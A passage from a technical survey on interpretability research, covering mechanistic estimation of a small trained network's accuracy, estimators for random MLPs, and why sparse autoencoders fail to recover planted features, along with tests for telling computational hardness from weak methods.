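Their sum is always the largest number so far (or 0, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 7 subtracts the newest number from this maximum. Neuron 6 subtracts it from a maximum that leaves out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 from one that leaves out the third-newest. The last two maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest.

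ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network cannot use the full construction. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

The analysis stops after these five neurons. Most of the other eleven have strong connections to many neurons, so they do not separate into small groups. The formulas for the five are also approximations, and ARC has not accounted for their errors, which matter more as the neurons become more complex. By the usual standards of circuit research, five neurons with a clear function would be a good result, but nobody can yet use them to deduce the network's 95.3% accuracy.

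### Attempts since January

ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does. The method must also work on average when noise is added to the weights, so a lucky guess on the original network would not count.

Readers of ARC's post have learned more about the network. One of them, Martin Keane, tracked which neurons are active at each step and found that the pattern is quite stable after a large number arrives. Once the pattern is known, fixed on-off switches can replace the ReLUs, and the remaining steps combine into one linear operation that standard methods can analyse. Keane also found that the neuron values move along a spiral over time. The angle reflects when a number arrived, and the output weights convert it into a position.

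This accounts for some of the neurons that ARC could not explain, but it does not yet estimate the network's accuracy. Part of it relies on observed activations, which a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce from the weights. It may also leave out the hardest part, which is explaining why the network fails on 4.7% of ordinary lists. When readers set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This simplification makes the mechanism easier to see, but it also removes the errors, so analyzing the simplified case cannot explain them.

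In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully. Hilton proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target, but called even that surprisingly difficult. By early December 2026, nobody had published a successful estimate for the 432-parameter network.

### Too many regions to check one by one

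ARC explained the 10-parameter network by checking every region in which it behaves linearly. Each region corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive neurons. That network has two neurons and runs for two steps, which gives 16 conceivable patterns, of which six occur. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and runs for ten steps, which gives 2^160 (about 1.5 × 10^48). Most of these may never occur, but the number that do grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step only quadrupled the number of regions, there would be about a million after ten steps.

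Checking a region adds at least one bit of surprise to an explanation. The network's weights take only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that covered a million regions separately would be far longer than the network. It would also take more computation than a good estimate from sampling.

This argument rules out only methods that treat each region separately. Each new number either sets a record or does not, which gives 1,024 possible patterns over ten steps, but a single proof by induction shows that neurons 2 and 4 track the maximum in all of them. Sampling does not depend on the number of regions either.

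### An estimator for random networks

ARC has beaten sampling on much larger networks, but only when their weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of a given multi-layer perceptron when its inputs follow a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

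The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If the weighted sum entering a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to get within 1% of that. In a wide random network, each neuron's weighted sum also roughly follows a bell curve, because it adds up many weakly related values. The method describes each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the averages and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's and ends with the network's average output.

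Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K, where n is the width. For a fixed depth and a small enough error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

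The advantage is especially useful for rare events. An event that happens once in 500,000 runs will probably never appear in 5,695 samples, so sampling provides almost no information about it. With about the same computation, the new method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%.

The 432-parameter network is outside the method's range in almost every respect. It is only 16 neurons wide, it applies ten steps in sequence, and its weights come from training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, while the method keeps only the low-order ones. ARC's plan to monitor training requires identifying which high-order cumulants matter, and ARC does not yet have an algorithm for this. The network also reuses its weights at every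 step, and ARC expects such reuse to make even random recurrent networks much harder than random multi-layer perceptrons.

Depth remains a problem for random networks too. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) launched a contest to improve the method. The networks in the first prize round were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, from the contest host AIcrowd, confirms that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's could compete.

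### Effort, mathematics or a barrier

The 432-parameter network's weights are public and its input distribution is known exactly. Together these determine the network's accuracy, so estimating it requires no further information. A single network also can't demonstrate a complexity barrier, which concerns how the required computation grows with size.

The network remains unexplained partly because researchers have put in too little effort. ARC argues that they have spent too much time partially understanding very complex models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. But ARC did work hard on this network and got stuck on specific problems, such as densely connected neurons and accumulating errors. It expects a solution to be mostly algorithmic and to combine the search for features with the symmetry-based checks that worked on the smaller networks. Nobody has such an algorithm,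 so more of the same manual analysis would probably not be enough.

The random-network estimator shows how missing mathematics can be mistaken for a fundamental limit. ARC had introduced the general approach in 2022. When Wu and colleagues removed two adjustments from their 2026 version, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling. One adjustment handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Different neurons are only weakly correlated in a wide network, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so cutting off the series leaves an error in those terms that persists as width grows. A researcher with only the unadjusted method could easily have concluded that no method could beat sampling.

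The evidence for a real barrier is weaker. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report one negative result in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. Sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling by enough to keep the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires a mechanistic estimator only to match sampling, and ARC has achieved the speedup in several cases, including random logical formulas.

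The principle is unproved, however, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has little success with trained networks to support it. ARC's Michael Winer wrote in June 2026 that the organization did not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator needs information about a network's structure. He added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Part of the 432-parameter network may also have no structure. Some of its errors could depend on accidental details of the weights, like the random-looking outputs for 1,024 settings. A full explanation would then treat those details as random, and an estimator could do little better than sampling on that part. To find out whether there is also a barrier, researchers would have to measure how the difficulty grows in networks with more input numbers and more neurons. ARC has published detailed analyses of only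 three of these networks, which is too few to show a trend.

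## Why do sparse autoencoders miss features that are known to be there?

Nobody has fully worked out why the 432-parameter network resists explanation. Researchers have made more progress in explaining why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss features, because they can plant features in artificial activations and then replace one part of the method at a time. These experiments show that the tool is at fault when dictionaries are small, but the cause is less clear when they are large.

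### What the training objective rewards

SAE training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. Neither term measures whether the SAE has found the network's own features, so we can expect training to find them only if they give the lowest sum, and sometimes they don't.

Suppose features A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 when active. B is active only when A is, as "dog" might be active only when "animal" is. A dictionary containing A and B reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its coefficients add up to 2 when both features are active. A dictionary containing A and (A + B)/√2 also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it represents the pair with one coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the second dictionary, which has no entry for B alone, an effect researchers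 call feature absorption.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using directions that are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The chance that any of the 73,728 entries could reach a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction was below 10^−315. With the BatchTopK design, the constrained SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Descriptions of its entries predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE. The two scored about the same (0.73 and 0.72) on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in without changing the language its people speak. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

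### Three features out of 3,200

In the simplest planted test by Korznikov and colleagues, the features are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature is active with probability 0.00625, so 20 are active on average. The researchers gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries.

The BatchTopK design keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, so one activation may use more entries than another. It explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK design keeps exactly the 20 largest coefficients for each activation and recovered 99.9% of the features, even though the true number of active features varies.

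This contrast shows a limitation of the tool because TopK's success rules out the other causes by showing that the features exist, that the activations determine them, and that a method can find them with a practical amount of compute. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule gives training less freedom to settle on a different representation, but they did not test this explanation.

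In the harder setting, some features are active in about 1 in 16 activations and others in only 1 in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The gap between 9% and 43% is again due to the tool. No method recovered the remaining 57%, so the experiment cannot show why they were missed. Some may be too rare to identify from the data, since a million activations would contain the rarest feature only about three times.

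TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. With 100 active entries, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary direction was 0.83 for TopK and between 0.38 and 0.50 for the other designs. But on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data, because their own results show that the Gemma scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features.

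### Giving the solver the true dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested an SAE's dictionary separately from its encoder by replacing the encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver. FISTA starts with every coefficient at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them slightly, setting the smallest to zero. It solves for each activation's coefficients from scratch, so it does not depend on which features appeared together in training.

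The team planted between 50 and 10,000 features, with at most ten active at once, and kept some combinations of features out of the training data. They scored recovery by the correlation between recovered and true strengths, where 1 is perfect. They then compared three dictionaries:

1. **The true dictionary.** FISTA scored at least 0.95 at every size, and at least 0.83 on combinations missing from the training data. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the strengths, and a practical method can do it.
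2. **The SAE's dictionary.** FISTA scored only about 0.15–0.4, roughly the same as the SAE's own encoder. Starting FISTA from the encoder's answer made no difference, and changing the weight of the penalty over a wide range helped little.
3. **A dictionary learned by a classical method.** This method, DL-FISTA, alternates between solving for the strengths with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the strengths fixed. It scored about 0.75–0.95 at the smaller sizes.

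Only the dictionary changed between the two tests, so the SAE's dictionary is the problem. Its entries had about the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions.

TopK was again an exception at small sizes. With 100 planted features, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using them. Only about half of the entries that TopK's encoder switched on were correct, so here the encoder was the weaker part. Starting from TopK's dictionary, the classical method reached 0.94 in about 5 rounds, compared with about 50 from a random start.

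More training data did not fix the SAEs. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 activations, and JumpReLU's score fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Because 1,000 activations were enough for another computationally feasible method, the SAEs' failure here was also a limitation of the tool.

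### Pythia and Gemma

Nobody has the true dictionary for a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat the first test on real activations. They instead trained classifiers on each method's output for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a news topic or a programming language. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Linear probe on raw activations |
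|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. The order of the methods fits the planted experiments, but the margins are small, and the tasks did not include new combinations of concepts, where the methods differed most in the planted experiments. Classifying text accurately does not establish that a dictionary contains the model's features, so the fault found in the planted experiments remains unconfirmed for language models.

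### A grid with no full recovery

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026), Plascencia reported a larger set of tests with planted features, following an open problem from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. In some settings, features come in parent-child pairs, with the child active only when its parent is. Plascencia trained 200 standard ReLU SAEs across ten settings and counted a run as a full recovery only if every feature had its own dictionary entry with a similarity of at least 0.95.

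No run recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but only 0.42% of the features across all runs had a matching entry. Even with a looser threshold of 0.90, the best setting matched an average of 34 of the 256 features. The proportion of entries the SAEs used at once was also 10 to 28 times the true proportion.

Absorption does not explain this result, because Plascencia found no merged pairs, even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. The example of A and B suggests that SAEs should merge a parent with its child, and merging is optimal in theory for two features. Training instead produced a third kind of solution, with directions spread between the true ones. Training for twice as long hardly changed it. None of a further 3,300 runs with the optimiser researchers normally use achieved full recovery either, although a third of them had too few dictionary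 entries to do so.

There was probably enough training data. Most features appeared about 8,000 times in training, and the rarest about 256 times. In the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, FISTA with the true dictionary began to work at about 2k·ln(d/k) dimensions, where d is the number of features and k the number active. For 256 features with eight active, that is about 55 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 64 here. But Plascencia did not run FISTA or a TopK SAE on these data, so this study does not isolate the cause as the other two did. The paper describes its result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what a trained SAE achieves, and does not claim that recovery is impossible.

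### More data and more agreement

Without planted features, researchers can still test whether more data makes SAEs agree with one another. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues reported that for a ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of entries that strictly matched their large reference SAE rose from 28% with 5 million training tokens to 47% with 50 million. Looser matches appeared with much less data. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of entries in the BatchTopK design matched strictly, but 67% had encoder and decoder directions that both picked out the same counterpart in the reference. But such counterparts can differ in meaning. One ReLU entry responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

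The study also proves that an SAE trained on a fixed random share of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it under four conditions. Both must have the same objective, there must be enough data for the averages in that objective to settle, training must find the best dictionary, and there must be only one best dictionary. SAEs with the same objective can therefore disagree because of too little data, poor optimisation or non-identifiability (more than one best dictionary). The rising agreement on Gemma suggests that too little data causes part of the disagreement.

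Agreement is still weaker than recovery. If absorption makes the wrong dictionary optimal, two well-trained SAEs can agree on the same wrong direction.

### Too few activations at large scale

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that every dictionary learner they tested failed with 5,000 or more planted features. With 5,000 features, the directions that the SAEs and DL-FISTA learned had a similarity of only about 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. They concluded that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem.

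But the experiment increased the number of features without adding data. The training set stayed at 5,000 activations, with ten features active in each, so every feature appeared less often as the dictionary grew:

| Planted features | Average appearances per feature | Result for DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | Similarity to the true directions above 0.9 |
| 500 | 100 | Still predicts held-out combinations better than a linear probe |
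| 5,000 | 10 | Similarity to the true directions about 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 5 | Correlation with the true strengths about 0.3 |

With 10,000 features, the 5,000 activations cannot determine the dictionary. Even if the exact strength of every feature in every activation were known, each dimension would give 5,000 equations for 10,000 unknown dictionary entries, so infinitely many dictionaries would fit. With 5,000 features, there are as many equations as unknown entries, but the strengths are unknown too, so the data are still insufficient. FISTA succeeds at these sizes when given the true dictionary because it then has nothing to learn from the training set.

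The methods therefore failed at the two largest sizes because the data in this experiment contained too little information. We can't tell from this result whether the same methods would succeed with more data or whether a complexity barrier would remain.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeFOND and tested it on SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. BeFOND recovered the feature directions more accurately than all the SAEs in the comparison, and it was better at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. A better method can therefore recover at least some of what those SAEs missed.

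Most SAE encoders calculate each entry from a single weighted sum of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that such a sum cannot give the exact probability that a feature is active if its direction partly overlaps with another's. The proof does not cover TopK, because whether one entry stays active depends on all the others. Overlapping features can explain the same part of an activation, so evidence for one can make the other less likely. If the grass is wet, for example, a wet roof points to rain and makes a sprinkler less likely. BeFOND accounts for this by replacing the encoder with repeated steps in which overlapping entries compete.

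BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to compensate for differences in how often features appear. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature contributes to an update only when it is active, so the directions of rare features improve slowly. In the harder setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the most common features are about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. If the coefficients stayed fixed, gradient descent would need at least 20,000 times as long to reduce the slowest error by the same proportion as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, reduces this difference but does not eliminate it. This slow learning is a limitation of the tools, but it may be impossible for any method to learn a feature that appears only a few times in the data.

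On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND scored 0.83 on the fact-editing test with its largest dictionary, compared with 0.75 for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. This gap is much larger than the one between ordinary and constrained SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but it is still indirect evidence about the model's own features. BeFOND also needs more computation because of its repeated steps.

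### When dictionary learning is hard

Even with enough data, learning a dictionary could be computationally intractable. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that it is NP-hard to find the dictionary that represents a given set of signals as sparsely as possible. It is also hard to approximate the best sparsity, even to within a large factor. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, proved NP-hardness in a different way, by reduction from the problem of finding the densest cut in a graph.

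Korznikov and colleagues cite both results as a reason to expect good reconstruction without recovery of the features. But these are worst-case results, where the signals can be chosen to encode a hard problem. In the simplest planted test, the features and their strengths were random, and TopK recovered almost all of the features, so worst-case hardness can't explain why the other designs failed on the same kind of data.

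Razaviyayn and colleagues then proposed an efficient method that reaches a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary offers an immediate improvement. It removed noise from images about as well as K-SVD, a standard algorithm. But removing noise requires only a good reconstruction, so this result doesn't show that the method finds the right directions, which interpretability requires.

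Other theorems show when dictionary learning is efficient. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) gave what it describes as the first algorithm with a guarantee, but the algorithm required perfect reconstruction and as many features as dimensions. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that handles more features than dimensions. It requires the dictionary to be incoherent, meaning that no two directions overlap by more than μ/√m, where m is the number of dimensions and μ is a small number. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) summarises the other main condition as slightly fewer than √m active features.

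Two activations that share a feature tend to be more alike than two that don't, so an algorithm can group similar activations and estimate one direction from each group. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) proves that a clustering method can approximately recover a dictionary. A rough calculation shows where √m comes from. If each activation has k active features, two activations have about k² pairs of different features. Each pair adds an overlap of about 1/√m, positive or negative, so the overlaps partly cancel and add up to noise of about k/√m. A shared feature adds about 1, so it stands out only if k is well below √m.

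The planted experiments do not follow this boundary:

| Experiment | √m | Active features | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, simplest setting | 10 | 20 | 99.9% of features recovered |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 features | 7 | 10 | Correlation of 0.98 |
| Plascencia | 8 | 4–8 | No full recovery |

The first two experiments succeeded outside the guaranteed range, and the third failed at or below √m. The comparison is rough because it ignores constants, and none of these small random dictionaries is incoherent enough to meet the theorem's exact conditions. The theorems give conditions that guarantee efficient learning, but learning can also succeed when they aren't met. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) seeks similar guarantees for SAEs, again assuming that each activation is a sparse combination of features.

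It is uncertain whether language models meet these conditions. For Gemma-2-2B, √m is 48, and Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with 80 to 320 active entries, but nobody knows how many features are really active. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* points out that real dictionaries are probably not random. When the dictionary is known, a solver can handle a number of active features proportional to m, which is far more than √m. When it is unknown, the paper gives algorithms that work in this range for some dictionaries. They run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. There could be a complexity barrier in this range, but the lack of a faster algorithm does not prove it.

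Some evidence of hardness in typical cases comes from the related problem of finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. Several dictionary-learning algorithms solve this problem as one of their steps. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) proves that low-degree polynomial algorithms, a large family that includes many standard methods, cannot detect the vector when nρ is much larger than √N, where N is the vector's length, ρ is the share of its entries that are non-zero, and n is the dimension of the subspace.

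For a dictionary with as many features as dimensions, the hidden vector lists one feature's strengths across N activations, and nρ is the average number of active features. The bound then applies only when N is much smaller than (nρ)². With an average of 100 active features, N must be far smaller than 10,000, whereas SAEs often train on hundreds of millions of activations. When there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition, the list of strengths no longer lies in the subspace, so the bound does not apply to the dictionaries that SAEs are meant to learn.

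## Which tests can tell a hard problem from a weak tool?

The planted experiments on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed the faulty part because the researchers knew the right answer and changed one thing at a time. Researchers can test other failures in a similar way. If one efficient method solves every problem in a class, that class has no complexity barrier, but the failure of a hundred methods doesn't prove there is a barrier, because a better method may still exist.

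### One success against many failures

The problem of finding a hidden direction in data shows how a claimed limit on algorithms can turn out to be wrong. Each data point has d coordinates. Its value is exactly 1 or −1 along the hidden direction and follows a bell curve along every other direction. The best known polynomial-time method needed somewhat more than d² points, and researchers believed no such method could do better. They had proved that low-degree polynomial algorithms fail with fewer than about d² points, and that sum-of-squares methods fail with fewer than about d^1.5.

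Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, solved the problem with d + 1 points, using an algorithm that finds short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid. With 1,000 coordinates, this method needs 1,001 points instead of about a million. They also proved that d − 1 points are not enough, so the number can hardly be reduced further.

The algorithm works only because the values are exactly 1 or −1, and a little noise breaks it. A noisy version of a closely related problem is hard if certain lattice problems from cryptography are hard. So the algorithm disproved the barrier only for exact data, much as Gaussian elimination solves the hidden parity only when every answer is correct.

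Repeated failures support a much weaker conclusion. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each setting, and none recovered the full dictionary. Zero successes in 20 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 13.9%. Pooling all 200 runs lowers the limit to 1.5%, assuming every setting has the same success rate. Both limits apply only to that kind of SAE and training procedure.

A proof that a family of algorithms fails is stronger evidence that a problem is hard, but an algorithm outside that family could still succeed. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) explains that researchers have to rely on such proofs because nobody has proved P ≠ NP, and that there may be no range of parameters where such a problem is hard.

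Indirect signs of hardness can also mislead. In a problem with the overlap-gap property, any two near-best solutions are either almost identical or very different. A method that improves its answer in small steps would have to pass through bad solutions to get from one near-best solution to a very different one. In several problems, this property appears just where the best known algorithms get stuck. But Li and Schramm (2024), in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, proved that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network also has this property, even though textbook algorithms solve that problem quickly. So finding several very different circuits that all work well does not show that such circuits are hard to find.

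### Planted structure and the right answer

When researchers plant structure themselves, they know there is something to find. If one method misses it and another computationally feasible method finds it in the same data, the first method was too weak.

Planted cases may be easier or harder than real networks. *SynthSAEBench* criticises common planted tests as too small and unrealistic. Its own artificial data reproduce several problems that researchers see in language models, such as SAEs that reconstruct activations well but learn poor features. This makes its results more relevant to real models, although similar symptoms can have different causes. Planted tests can also be too hard, because random feature directions contain no pattern that a method could use, whereas a trained network's features may be organised in some way.

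When researchers know the right answer, they can also check whether it scores best on the method's own objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained to use only five entries at a time had a reconstruction error of 2.73. One built from the true features, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tended to occur together.

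A better search would not fix this, because a wrong answer scores better on the objective than the true features do. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features but set the limit slightly too low, and training moved away from them. When the limit matched the true number of active features, the SAE learned the features correctly in both experiments, so the failure came from a setting that researchers can change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the limit is too low in most commonly used SAEs.

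If the right answer had scored better than the trained SAE, the failure would have been in the search. That result alone would not have shown whether the search was weak or the problem was hard.

Oracle substitution has the same limitation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true dictionary and so showed that the learned one was at fault, but they did not show that anyone could learn a good one with a practical amount of resources.

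### Partial hints

A researcher can instead reveal only part of the answer and see how much help the method needs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs while changing the limit on active entries, which always ended at the correct value of 11. The SAE that started with a limit of 20 found the right features, but the one that started with a limit of 2 kept many wrong ones. Both finished with the same objective and the same kind of data, so the difference came from the search, and a better starting point was enough to fix the failure.

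A hint can also give away the hard part of a problem, so solving the problem with a hint doesn't show that the original is easy unless the hint is easy to obtain. Other hints can rule out almost every wrong answer without making the search easier. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) studies such hints for the problem of finding a hidden group of linked points. Suppose a million points contain a hidden group of 100, and a hint divides the points into 100 equal blocks that each contain exactly one member of the group. This hint cuts the number of possible groups from about 10^442 to 10^400.

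*Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) assumes that the problem stays hard with this hint. As evidence, it reports that when a hint reveals little enough, two large families of algorithms need a group of about √n points (1,000 here), the same as without a hint.

### A second method, or the same one again

A researcher should vary the method's settings before concluding that a feature is absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an SAE may miss a variable because of the choice of layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. In Plascencia's experiments, dictionary size mattered most. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 entries raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

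Disagreement between runs is harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the SAE's objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a different explanation. If a concept lies on a curved surface, several sets of directions can cover the surface equally well, and each run may find a different set.

Researchers can look for evidence of either explanation by comparing the runs' objective scores and the regions their features span. If one run scores clearly better, the others stopped too early. If all the runs score equally well and their features span the same region, the data probably allow more than one answer. The unstable GPT-2 features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied fit the second pattern.

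For circuits, the choice of prompts can also cause disagreement. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, measure this by running a discovery method many times, deleting each example with probability p before each run. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the runs, they include it. If it is absent from more than a share τ, they exclude it, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, each decision then holds for every dataset within

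r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

edits of the original, rounded down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples cannot change the decision. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

However, a stable answer can still be wrong. If the discovery method misses the same backup component in every run, this procedure will accept the incomplete answer.

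### Error against computation, data and size

Plotting a method's error against the amount of data can suggest what limits the method. If the error falls as the data grow, the method was short of data. If the error levels off while another method keeps improving on the same data, the limitation is in the first method.

If results stay flat as computation increases, this shows only that more of the same training will not help. Doubling the training hardly changed Plascencia's SAEs, and the usual optimiser reached the same plateau in about ten minutes instead of ten hours. A step-by-step search for the hidden parity also gives flat results, even though elimination finds it almost immediately.

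A researcher can look for a complexity barrier by plotting the computation that the best known method needs against the problem size, n. Each doubling of n multiplies n³ by eight, but it multiplies 2^n by a factor that keeps growing. Growth like 2^n is evidence of a barrier, although a better method may still avoid that growth. The amount of data must also increase with n, because a shortage of data can look like a barrier, as it did in the tests with 5,000 or more planted features.

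### Random baselines and reductions

Random baselines test whether a method's score is informative, but they don't measure how hard the problem is. A researcher can run the same method on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, or replace the learned directions with random ones. If the random version scores as well as the real one, the score does not show whether the method found the structure.

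The researcher then needs a different score. Shi and colleagues report that tests of control over a specific task can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones when other scores cannot. They add that a small part of the activation can have a large effect on behaviour, so a method can explain most of the variance and still miss that part.

A reduction from a known hard problem is the strongest evidence that a problem is itself hard. But the proof covers only the exact problem it states, under its own assumptions, so the clique reduction does not show that roughly faithful circuits are hard to find in trained networks.

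A theorem about trained networks would need a reduction that produces typical cases, which is much harder to construct. *Algorithmic Obstructions in the Random Number Partitioning Problem* (2021) notes that typical-case problems have no counterpart to the theory of NP-completeness. Researchers usually start from another typical-case problem that they believe is hard, such as finding the hidden group, and must turn its random instances into realistic instances of the new problem. If they can't find such a reduction, they still don't know whether the new problem is easy.

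### Bounding the error from both sides

A researcher can often bound a method's worst error without knowing the right answer. An attack searches for inputs with large error, and any error it finds is a lower bound on the worst error. A verifier gives an upper bound by proving that the error stays below some value for every input in a given set. The worst error is known if the two bounds are close, but if they are far apart, the attack or the verifier is too weak.

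In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied this to SAEs and to transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP. They defined the faithfulness gap as the largest difference in any coordinate between the sparse network's output and what it should reproduce.

They took 1,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a standard collection of text, and in each chose a target word that has several meanings. They paraphrased the words before the target at three levels: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word, or having a language model rewrite the text. For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the target word across its paraphrases and found the smallest box that contained them all. Within this box, each coordinate can take any value between its lowest and highest in the paraphrases.

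For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers. A rise in the upper bound alone could have come from the verifier becoming less precise, but the attacks also found larger errors, so the error itself rose. Relative error may not have risen, though, because the bounds are absolute and activations tend to be larger in later layers.

The verifier was less precise for other models. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper bounds on the gap were 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changed. For full rewrites, they were 0.187 and 1.935, so the true gap could be anywhere in a tenfold range. The verifier could not determine whether 131,037 of the 131,072 dictionary entries would stay on or off throughout the box for these rewrites.

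Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty on the range of errors possible within the box. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the new SAE was harder to attack. The model and the sentences had not changed, so much of the original gap came from how the SAE was trained.

Retraining improved the guarantee over large boxes but weakened it close to the original sentence. In a separate test with boxes that extended only 0.01 from the original activation, retraining raised the median certified bound from 11.0 to 30.4.

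### Testing the explanation for the unstable features

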